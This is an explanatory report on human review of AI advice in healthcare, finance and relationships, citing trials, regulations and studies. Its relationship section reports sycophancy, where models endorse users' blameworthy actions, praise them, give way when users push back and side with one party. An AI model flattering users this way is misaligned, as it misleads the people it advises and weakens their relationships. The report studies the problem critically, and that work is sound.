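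### What happened with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE with real patients. The researchers invited adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic to chat with it up to five days beforehand, and 100 completed the conversation. They excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them, so the woman with the antidepressant could not have taken part.

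Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, so a physician watched every chat live on a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the AI's replies could cause harm, or if the patient wanted to end it. The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up in three cases. Two concerned emergencies, where a rare lapse does the most damage. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in the other, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third case, the physician corrected a statement that a past operation was still to come.

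The next check was weaker. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read either. The patients still had a full appointment, so this probably did them little harm. An unread summary would matter much more in a clinic where it replaced some of the doctor's own questions.

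Live supervision also takes a physician's time throughout the chat. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less time-consuming arrangement at Alan, a telehealth company whose chatbot, Mo, answers patients at once. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. That is soon enough to correct bad advice about lowering an antidepressant dose over several weeks, but it could be too late for someone with chest pain. Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from the chatbot.

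### Rules that reward review

Some rules give producers a reason to have a clinician check AI output. California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030), in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

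Exempting reviewed messages from the notice is a sensible way to encourage review. One experiment in the review by Hu and colleagues found that people were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they knew AI had helped write it, so a clinic has some reason to avoid the notice. A notice that appears only on unreviewed messages also lets patients know which messages to treat with more care.

But the law treats reading a draft as if it meant catching the errors in it. The physicians who sent a reassuring message about a child with ketoacidosis had the draft in front of them and were supposed to review it. In California, such a message could go out without a notice that AI was involved, and the parent would have less reason to question it than if nobody had read it. UC San Diego's default line, which mentions both the AI and the physician, seems better for patients. It would be better still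 if the software added the word "reviewed" only after the physician had done something to justify it.

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals uses review to gather evidence that less review is needed. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state bars it from starting new prescriptions, changing a treatment or handling controlled substances. The trial also excludes drugs that require regular laboratory tests. These limits lower the stakes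 and simplify the reviewer's task to a choice between renewing the prescription and asking a doctor.

Physicians check the renewals of the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. Accounts of the next phase differ. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a later check of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while the state's FAQ mentions a 10% sample.

According to TechTarget, the system referred 28% of requests to a physician in its first five months and recommended renewal for the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so for every 100 requests they approved about 65 renewals and questioned six or seven. Once physicians stop reviewing recommendations in advance, those six or seven would go straight to a pharmacy. Most would probably do no harm, since a second physician usually found the questioned renewals appropriate.

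The first phase can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If the system recommends renewal for 180 of the 250 patients and physicians find no dangerous recommendations, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 60. (When something never happens in *n* cases, statisticians usually put the upper limit of its rate at 3/*n*.) This limit assumes physicians catch every dangerous case. If they caught only a third, as in the experiment with drafted messages, the limit would rise to 1 in 20. Renewals are easier to check than free text, so the real detection rate is probably higher. But if a program relaxes review when physicians agree with the AI, the people running it need to know whether physicians agree because the AI is right or because they have stopped looking closely. Utah could find out by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations into the cases physicians see, as long as someone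 removes them before they reach a pharmacy.

The people who license Utah's clinicians oppose the trial. They say it blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026), and the state's medical licensing board asked for its suspension. The Utah Office of AI Policy replied that physicians review every recommendation in the first phase. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones, which are the reason for the trial. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office has also begun an independent review of the results. This matters because all the reviewing physicians so far have worked for Doctronic.

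### Chatbots that no clinician reads

People who ask a general chatbot about their health have none of these safeguards. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do. The researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions drawn from ten medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

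Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group.

So most of the models' knowledge never reached the user. A person who does not know which symptoms matter may leave out the important one, and may then pick the wrong suggestion from a list. A physician's review would help with choosing a suggestion but only partly with the missing symptom, since the physician would also see only what the patient had typed. The interview in g-AMIE is designed to draw out such symptoms by having the AI keep asking questions before anyone gives advice. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. The participants were also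 imagining an illness, and someone actually in pain might describe it more fully or stop reading sooner.

Still, as the control group illustrates, the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine or a guess. Waiting for a professional is also risky. In a statement that Medical Economics (2026) quotes, Doctronic argues that a three-week wait for an appointment can leave patients without their blood pressure pills, which makes a stroke or heart attack more likely. According to Fortune (2026), state officials similarly say the trial is meant to prevent gaps in medication and relieve doctors in rural areas, where doctors are scarce. The argument is good, although Doctronic has an obvious interest in making it. In the NOHARM benchmark, too, giving no recommendation had the potential for severe harm more often than the recommendations of any of the AI systems did.

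The harm from waiting counts against review, and it varies enormously between questions. For a patient who has taken the same blood pressure drug for two years, the chance of a dangerous renewal is small, but a three-week gap in treatment is risky. If prior review requires a three-week wait, it may well do more harm than good. A better solution would be a short emergency supply while a physician checks the request.

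A person with signs of a stroke should be told immediately to call an ambulance, whatever the source of the advice. If a chatbot instead tells them to rest and see how they feel in the morning, they could miss the hours in which treatment works. A clinic that lets AI send urgent warnings immediately should therefore still have a clinician review any reassurance before it is sent. The woman with the antidepressant feels well and still has tablets, so she can keep taking them until her doctor replies.

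## Review of financial advice

US brokerage rules required human review of certain messages to investors long before language models existed. Whether the strictest requirement applies depends mainly on how many people receive a message, so a newsletter often gets a closer check than an email advising one client on how to invest her life savings.

### Which messages a supervisor must approve

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates US brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts written messages by audience. If a message goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, it is a "retail communication", and a registered principal, a supervisor with the appropriate FINRA qualification, must approve it before the firm uses it. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence". The firm must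 have written procedures for reviewing correspondence, train its staff in them and check that staff follow them, but it doesn't have to review every message before sending it.

Suppose a broker uses AI to write a newsletter recommending a bond fund to 300 customers and an email advising a widow to move her whole pension into the same fund. Under Rule 2210, a principal must approve the newsletter, but the broker can send the email without a principal seeing it. Although the newsletter could mislead more people, the email could do much more damage to the one person who receives it. Anthropic's policy would instead require a qualified person to review the tailored email but not the newsletter.

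The rule also exempts some messages to large audiences from a principal's approval. These include posts in interactive online forums and retail communications that neither recommend anything nor promote the firm, such as an article explaining how bonds work.

FINRA applies the same categories to chatbots. The replies a chatbot writes for individual customers are probably correspondence, but a pitch for a fund that it sends to hundreds of customers is more like a newsletter. A firm may not know in advance which its chatbot will produce.

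Partly for this reason, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes letting each firm decide which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. Firms would consider, among other things, how complex the product is, who prepared the message, whether it makes a recommendation and whether it appears tailored to an individual. FINRA argues that AI can produce messages too fast and in too large a volume for the current requirement to work well. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA does not appear to have adopted the change yet.

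The proposal would match review to the stakes better than counting recipients does, but it would leave the judgement of risk to firms that save money by reviewing less. FINRA would require them to keep evidence that they had followed their procedures and to produce it on request, which is more than Anthropic or OpenAI asks of its customers. The change would also not help the widow, because it concerns messages to larger audiences.

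FINRA's *GenAI* guidance for 2026 says that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. It suggests that firms test their systems, log prompts and outputs, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors. Member firms' most common use of generative AI is to summarise documents and extract information from them. Clients may never see these summaries, but a summary can hide an error from a reviewer. If the AI summary of a client's file omits that she needs the money for a house next year, an adviser who checks a recommendation against the summary will miss any conflict with that need.

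*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, FINRA suggests blocking access to systems for trading, payments and account changes. A strict limit is sensible there because a bad trade, unlike bad written advice, can't be held for a reviewer. Firms' policies seem to lag behind their use of AI. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight by August.

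### Guidance, advice and the UK's middle category

In the UK, the main legal boundary is between guidance and regulated advice, and it depends on how specific a recommendation is. Guidance explains the options, for example how a pension differs from a savings account. Regulated advice recommends a particular investment to a particular person, and a firm generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority to give it. Someone with £30,000 in a current account can easily find guidance, but full advice may cost more than they are willing to pay.

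A newly regulated activity called targeted support falls between the two. It lets authorised firms make recommendations to groups of consumers who share characteristics and financial needs, according to FinTech Global's *AI financial advice boom exposes a dangerous advice gap* (2026). For example, a bank might suggest a type of fund to all customers with a large cash balance, no expensive debts and no plans to spend the money within five years.

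Targeted support makes thorough review much cheaper because a qualified person can check a recommendation once for a whole group of customers. But a customer who is about to lose half her savings in a divorce could still match the group's description, and nobody would have looked at her case. If the bank defines the group badly, the same mistake affects everyone in it. Targeted support is therefore best suited to recommendations that would do little harm to a customer they don't fit.

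### What approved material still gets wrong

Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI drafts and counted how many of them physicians caught. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on advisers or compliance staff who review AI-drafted financial advice.

FINRA's records of ordinary marketing material are a rough substitute. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal (a qualified supervisor) has to approve each one first. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff examined 172,898 communications that firms had filed after first using them and found 10% noncompliant, or roughly 17,000 that a principal had approved. Of another 4,501 that firms filed before use, 24% were noncompliant. Most of those failures came from firms in their first year of membership, where 69% of 1,295 filings were noncompliant. Their principals also had to be qualified, so a qualification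 evidently does not guarantee that a reviewer knows what to look for.

These figures show that approval leaves many problems in place, but they don't show how many faults the principals corrected before filing, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Some of the faults may have been as small as a missing disclosure, and AI may have had no part in most of the material. FINRA's own check took 15 business days on average in 2025, so a customer could read an advertisement already in use and buy the fund before the check was finished.

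### Why the reviewer needs the client's file

A financial recommendation can be accurate and still wrong for the customer who gets it. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. FINRA confirms that the regulation also covers recommendations a firm makes with AI. To judge whether a recommendation is suitable, a reviewer has to know the customer's age, debts, other savings and tax position, when they will need the money, and how large a loss they could bear. A reviewer can recognize some misleading advertisements without these details.

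The information in a client's file can be unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) concerns the question advisers commonly ask about how much risk a client is willing to take. When a US survey asked the same households this question twice, two years apart, 41% changed their answer. The researchers then gave seven language models 800 real household profiles and changed only that answer. The models based the share of stocks largely on the answer, and most relied on it as heavily as they did when the researchers told them it was very reliable.

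Warning the models that the client's answer about risk was unreliable made some of them steadier, but they also gave more weight to the client's age and moved cautious clients towards a standard middle allocation. For clients who had said they would take no risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. Neither allocation is clearly right, because the lower one may take a passing mood too seriously and the higher one overrides what the client said she wanted. A reviewer cannot settle this from the draft or from the single answer on file. She would need to ask the client again, ideally about a specific loss, such as what the client would do after losing $30,000 out of $100,000.

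An adviser who has the client's file can still miss some problems. *One Size Fits None* (2026) compared the portfolios that four language models built for different clients, with and without web search. With search, all four models built better-diversified portfolios, but three also gave different clients more similar ones, apparently because the models settled on the same current products. An adviser checking one client's draft would see a well-diversified portfolio and approve it. Only someone who compared many drafts would notice that a 28-year-old and a 60-year-old had been given much the same portfolio.

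### Portfolios from models and from advisers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared people and AI in that way. In late 2019 and early 2020 they surveyed 190 financial advisers at private banks in Western Europe, who averaged about 11 years' experience. Each adviser read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, from the safest (1) to the riskiest (7).

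The researchers later gave the same cases to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. One version of the prompt described only the client. The other added the profile of one of the human advisers, including how the adviser invested his or her own money.

| Who chose | Average portfolio | Steps safer than the advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional advisers | 3.68 | – |
| GPT-4o, client only | 3.50 | 0.19 |
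| GPT-4o, with an adviser's profile | 2.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemini, client only | 2.53 | 1.15 |
| Gemini, with an adviser's profile | 3.02 | 0.67 |

Under the researchers' assumptions about markets, moving one step down the scale lowers a client's expected return by about 0.98 to 1.07 percentage points a year and barely reduces long-term volatility. Only Gemini, when it wasn't given the adviser's profile, gave advice more than one step safer than the advisers' own. GPT-4o's advice, when it was given only the client's information, would have lowered expected return by about 0.2 points a year.

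The published version of the study covers nine models, including some from Anthropic. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most were still too cautious and responded less than the advisers did to differences between clients. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 came close to the advisers' overall pattern of choices. A reviewer therefore can't apply the same correction to every draft, such as adding a little more risk, because that would make some models' advice worse.

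"Too cautious" here means more cautious than the advisers, who had biases of their own. Advisers who held more shares tended to have clients who held more too. Going by the figures in the working paper, an adviser with 31 percentage points more of their own money in shares had clients with about 5 points more. Clients may simply choose advisers who think as they do, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of bias. The fictional cases are better evidence, because every adviser saw the same ten clients. In those cases, the advisers' own taste for risk made little difference to most choices, but it raised the odds that they would recommend the riskiest portfolios. The researchers call this projection. GPT-4o showed no projection, and Gemini showed it only when given the adviser's profile.

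Baeckström and Matkovskyy favour having AI write a first draft that a professional can challenge or override. This is reasonable, but they did not test it, and it may not always improve the advice because advisers can project their own preferences onto clients. An adviser who likes shares might "correct" a cautious draft that suited the client and approve a reckless one. When the researchers looked at real clients, older and more experienced advisers projected less, so it matters who reviews the draft.

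It also matters what the reviewer charges. King's College London gives the following estimates for £100,000 invested for 20 years:

| Source of the recommendation | Estimated value after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Average adviser, before fees | £230,700 |
| Average adviser, after a 1% annual fee | £190,300 |
| Most cautious AI configuration, no fee | £189,100 |

A typical fee cancels nearly all of the advisers' advantage over the worst of the models, and a client who pays more than 1.03% a year would do better with the AI. The estimates leave out other services that advisers provide, such as stopping a frightened client from selling everything in a crash. Still, someone who pays 1% a year mainly to have a person check her portfolio could spend as much on fees as the AI's error would have cost her. Paying once for a single review would let her keep most of the gain from correcting the error.

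Clients are poorly placed to judge whether human review is worth paying for. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on AI investment advice, found that involving a human adviser helped largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing, not because clients believed a person and an AI together would give better advice. This appeal may help someone who would otherwise ignore sound advice, but an adviser who approves drafts without reading them could make bad advice just as appealing.

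### An error with no wrong sentence

Reviewers could easily let a difference of one percentage point in yearly return pass, partly because it sounds trivial. Suppose a 35-year-old woman has $100,000 in a retirement account and won't touch it for 30 years. A portfolio that suits her should earn about 6% a year, but the AI draft recommends a more cautious one that should earn 5%. At a yearly return *r*, her account will hold $100,000 × (1 + *r*)³⁰ after 30 years, which is about $574,000 at 6% and $432,000 at 5%.

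| Years | At 6% | At 5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $179,000 | $163,000 | $16,000 |
| 20 | $321,000 | $265,000 | $55,000 |
| 30 | $574,000 | $432,000 | $142,000 |

By the time she retires, she has about a quarter less than she could have had. At 6%, she would have needed only about $75,000 at the start to finish with $432,000, so the advice costs her as much as losing $25,000 from her account on the first day. She would notice a missing $25,000 immediately, but she may never notice this loss because her balance more than quadruples and she has nothing to compare it with.

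Financial advice can be wrong for a client even when every statement in it is true. For example, bonds usually fluctuate less than shares, and a balanced portfolio suits many investors. Advice based on these facts might be excellent for a client who needs the money in three years, or for one who would panic and sell after a bad month, but wrong for another. A reviewer who checks such a draft line by line may find nothing to correct, as with an omission in a medical reply.

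Suppose the draft also tells the woman that she can pay in $2,000 more this year than tax law allows. This is the less serious of the two errors. The reviewer can look up the limit in a minute, and a simple program could also check it. If the mistake gets through, the woman can usually withdraw the excess before the tax deadline. An experiment that planted only errors of this sort would make financial reviewers look much better than they are.

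If one draft in ten contained a mismatch that would cost $25,000, and reviewers caught only one in ten of those mismatches, review would save an average of $250 per draft. That would pay for some of an adviser's time, but perhaps not enough for her to talk to the client, and without that conversation she may catch fewer than one in ten.

Reviewers can easily check for errors that break a rule only if they know the current rule. FINRA Rule 2210 has long banned most predictions of investment performance in messages to the public. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) describes a new exception, which the SEC approved in October 2026. Firms will be able to show projected returns if they have procedures for keeping them relevant to the intended audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of where the figures came from. The exception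 is mainly for institutions and other sophisticated investors, and firms generally still may not put projections in material for the general public. A reviewer using last year's checklist would remove a projection that the exception allows a firm to show a pension fund, while a reviewer who has heard only that the ban was relaxed might leave a projection in a newsletter for ordinary savers.

Firms also pass on fund managers' projections. FINRA does not generally expect firms to verify every assumption independently, but they must evaluate the source and consider whether the available information supports the figure. That would be a good standard for AI-generated numbers too. A reviewer rarely has time to recalculate a forecast, but she can ask where a figure such as 6% came from and reject the forecast if nobody knows.

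### When people ask a chatbot about money

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) cite industry surveys suggesting that over half of US and UK adults have used language models for guidance on their own finances, though a Gallup poll found much lower use. Most people with a question about money have no adviser, so the useful comparison is between the AI's advice and what they would do on their own. In an article from Stanford's business school, where he works, de Silva calls the models' advice imperfect but better than how many people make decisions.

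The article also reports that the models had trouble adjusting a person's spending after a shock such as losing a job, and that they let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. They told retired people to spend their savings too slowly, often following the rule of thumb that it is safe to withdraw 3–4% a year, which many human advisers also recommend. A reviewer taught the same rule would probably not recognize this advice as a mistake.

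The quality of the advice also depended on the prompt. People with little financial knowledge said less about their situation, and the models gave them less personalized advice. In the researchers' simulations, following this advice left them nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. Inexperience with AI widened the gap further. The people who most need someone to check the advice are therefore probably also the least likely to have an adviser who could.

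Bean and colleagues found a similar problem in health, where people left out symptoms that the model needed. Reviewing the finished reply would only partly help in either field. If a man asks where to invest $20,000 and doesn't mention that he owes $15,000 on credit cards, the model may suggest a good fund, and an adviser who sees only his question and the reply may agree. Either of them could catch the mistake by first asking whether he has any debts.

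## Review of relationship advice

A person checking AI advice about a couple's quarrel normally has only one side's account. Nobody keeps a record of a marriage to check that account against, whereas a financial adviser who suspects that a client has debts can ask for a credit report. Two sensible reviewers could also read the same account and recommend opposite things.

### One side of a quarrel

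Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister hasn't spoken to him since he missed her wedding for a work trip, and asks whether he owes her an apology. The chatbot replies that he had no choice and that she should understand. A reviewer might think this is too easy on him, but she couldn't learn from the chat that he had promised to give a speech. His sister could tell the reviewer, but asking her would reveal a conversation he may have wanted to keep private.

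Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, makes a similar point about teenagers who use Claude. It says good relationship advice needs context that a friend or counsellor has and Claude lacks. A human reviewer at a company would also lack that context.

Friends, priests and newspaper columnists give relationship advice without a licence. Perhaps for that reason, the AI companies leave relationships off their lists of high-risk fields, so the person who asks is usually the only reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute's study found that people mostly report following personal advice from AI, so it matters whether they can tell when the advice is too kind to them.

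### How often models take the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should disagree. Researchers used to test for it mainly with facts, for example by checking whether a model would agree that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked instead at whether models affirm what users do. A model can flatter a user while disagreeing with the user's statement, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

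The researchers gave three sets of questions to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. They then used a language model to classify whether each reply endorsed the user's action, and left out replies with no clear position.

| Type of question | Number | People who endorsed the action | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
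| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it is a difference in percentage points, and the models endorsed the user in nearly nine out of ten general requests for advice.

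The Reddit posts are the best test of one-sided accounts. They come from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers saw only the poster's account and still concluded that the poster was at fault, while the models sided with the poster about half the time. Reddit's users have their own norms, but the result held when the researchers compared the models with paid raters instead. GPT-4o is an old model now, and current ones may side with users less often.

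### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum in which GPT-4o had sided with the poster. They read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour in a warm or machine-like style. In the second, 801 people considered the same conflicts, but some were told that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an agreeable or critical model in a live eight-turn chat.

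Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares those who got agreement with those who got criticism.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
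| Own conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The two effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use, at about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Half a point is modest, but it followed a single conversation. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After criticism, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after agreement.

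The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much the agreeable replies hardened people and how much the critical ones softened them. Cheng and colleagues also measured only intentions and did not check whether participants later apologised.

Treating repair as the good outcome is a problem in the live chats, because nobody had established who was to blame and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Greater willingness to apologise could harm a person whose partner mistreats them. The assumption makes sense for the imagined conflicts, where many readers had found the author at fault.

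### Why users are poor reviewers of agreeable answers

Participants rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. Its agreement had a greater effect on participants who thought it was more objective.

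People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it changed their judgement just as much. Anthropic and California both rely on notices that disclose the use of AI in other fields, but such a notice would probably do little to protect people here.

The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The man who missed the wedding is unlikely to notice this omission, since he didn't mention his sister's feelings either.

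Users' poor judgement can also affect later models, because companies train models partly on users' ratings. If people reward flattery, training can produce more of it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships. Anthropic gives the example of a user who sends a confrontational message exactly as the AI drafted it and may later regret it. According to The Decoder, users at the time gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

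A friend who knows both people is often the best available reviewer, because she can compare the advice with things the user left out. Agreeable AI may make people a little less inclined to ask her. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study of 1,364 people in four groups. Three groups had personal conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, and the fourth had no AI. The gap between people's inclination to ask AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was about a third of a point smaller, on a seven-point scale, in the agreeable group than in the neutral group. This difference seemed to come largely from feeling understood.

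### Anthropic's study of its own chatbot

Cheng and colleagues used posts and staged conversations, while Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers what people actually asked. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and reduced them to about 639,000 by counting each user once. It then used software to identify the 37,657 conversations, about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

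Another automated classifier rated sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It classed 9% of all conversations as sycophantic, and 25% of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%, but far fewer people asked about it. Relationships accounted for an eighth of all conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

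The 25% is not comparable with the 51% for the Reddit posts, because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose authors were at fault, while many of Claude's users will have had a fair complaint.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Good reviewers question answers, but here questioning was associated with more sycophancy. A user who says "You're not being fair to me" may simply be asking for agreement, and if the model gives way, it drops the one useful objection in the conversation. The figures are correlational, so harder conversations might produce both more pushback and more sycophancy.

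Anthropic also had the conversations rated by how much was at stake. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that the stakes were high or extremely high in 94% of legal conversations, 82% of those about parenting, 81% about health and 80% about finance. ThePrint gives no figure for relationships, and Anthropic says high-stakes questions were especially common in the same four areas. An average for relationships would hide wide variation, because the category covers both how to text a crush and whether to leave a violent husband. ThePrint also reports that Claude acknowledged its limits in 47% of all conversations and in 72% of the very high-stakes ones.

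### Retraining, and who did the grading

Anthropic used these results to train its next models. Its researchers identified the ways people push Claude towards flattery, such as criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and created fictional relationship conversations that included them. Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

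To test the result, the researchers took conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older models had been sycophantic. They gave a new model the first part of each conversation as if it had written the sycophantic replies itself, then graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

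That is a large improvement, but Anthropic changed many things between the two models and does not claim to know how much the new training contributed. The choice of conversations may also favour the newer model. If researchers select conversations because an older model did badly in them, some of those failures will have been bad luck, and almost any other model would do better in those conversations.

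Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading automatically to protect users' privacy, and staff checked a small number of its decisions on conversations that users had agreed to share. Because the grader is also a Claude model, it may share some of the faults it is looking for. Automated graders can also be too strict. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, humans nearly always gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash lower sycophancy scores than a GPT judge did. The grader, like Claude, has only the user's account, so it can judge whether Claude was too confident about an absent husband but not whether Claude was right about him.

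### How far human judges agree

In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) wrote 110 requests to test whether an AI agent helps people manipulate others. Half were written from the viewpoint of a would-be manipulator, such as "Help me keep someone emotionally hooked on me", and half from the viewpoint of a possible victim seeking help. Three annotators independently labelled 60 of the replies from a small model, Llama 3.2.

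| Label | Average agreement between two annotators | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The reply refuses | 98% | 0.90 |
| The reply gives protective guidance | 80% | 0.59 |
| The reply helps with something harmful | 81% | 0.49 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the share of pairs of labels that disagree, and *D*ₑ is the share that would disagree if the labels were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

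For harmful help, the annotators disagreed 19% of the time, so *D*ₒ is 0.19. An alpha of 0.49 then implies that *D*ₑ is about 0.37, which means chance alone would have produced 63% agreement. Chance agreement is this high because the annotators must have labelled only about a quarter of the replies harmful, so they would often have agreed by accident that a reply was harmless. Their actual agreement of 81% is about halfway between 63% and 100%. Protective guidance has a higher alpha despite slightly lower agreement because its labels were split more evenly, so chance would have produced less agreement.

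The annotators could easily see whether a reply refused, but to judge harm, they had to guess what the user wanted and how the advice would affect someone else. If a company had only one reviewer on duty, whether it sent some replies would therefore depend on who was working that day. Real conversations may be harder to judge, since Tan and colleagues wrote each request to represent either a manipulator or a victim, and real users are not labeled this way.

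### Where therapy law begins

Illinois law requires a licensed professional only when advice becomes therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* of August 2025 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Licensed professionals include marriage and family therapists.

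A therapist in Illinois may let AI draft a treatment plan or a therapeutic recommendation only if she reviews and approves the draft. She may use AI for notes and scheduling, but remains fully responsible for the output. She may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, talk to clients therapeutically, or detect their emotions or mental states. The penalty for a violation can be up to $10,000.

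The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. It probably also doesn't cover a general chatbot that tells a man whether to apologise to his sister, but it might cover a reply that offers to treat the depression behind his quarrels.

Colorado passed a similar law, *House Bill 26-1195*, in June 2026. It differs mainly in letting AI talk to a client if the therapist takes part at the same time.

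| Use of AI | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist has AI draft a treatment plan | Allowed if she reviews and approves it | Allowed if she reviews and approves it |
| AI talks to a client about his feelings while the therapist takes part | Banned | Allowed |
| AI talks to the client alone and the therapist reads the chat later | Banned | Banned |
| A coaching app helps a user with a quarrel | Probably allowed if it does not offer therapy | Allowed if it does not diagnose or treat disorders and says it cannot replace clinical care |

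Colorado's lawmakers evidently distinguished review before use from a later check, since under the law, reading an interaction afterwards does not count as taking part. But the last row matters most for everyday advice. A couple's therapist could break the law by giving her clients a chatbot to use between sessions, while the same couple could download a coaching app that no professional has ever looked at.

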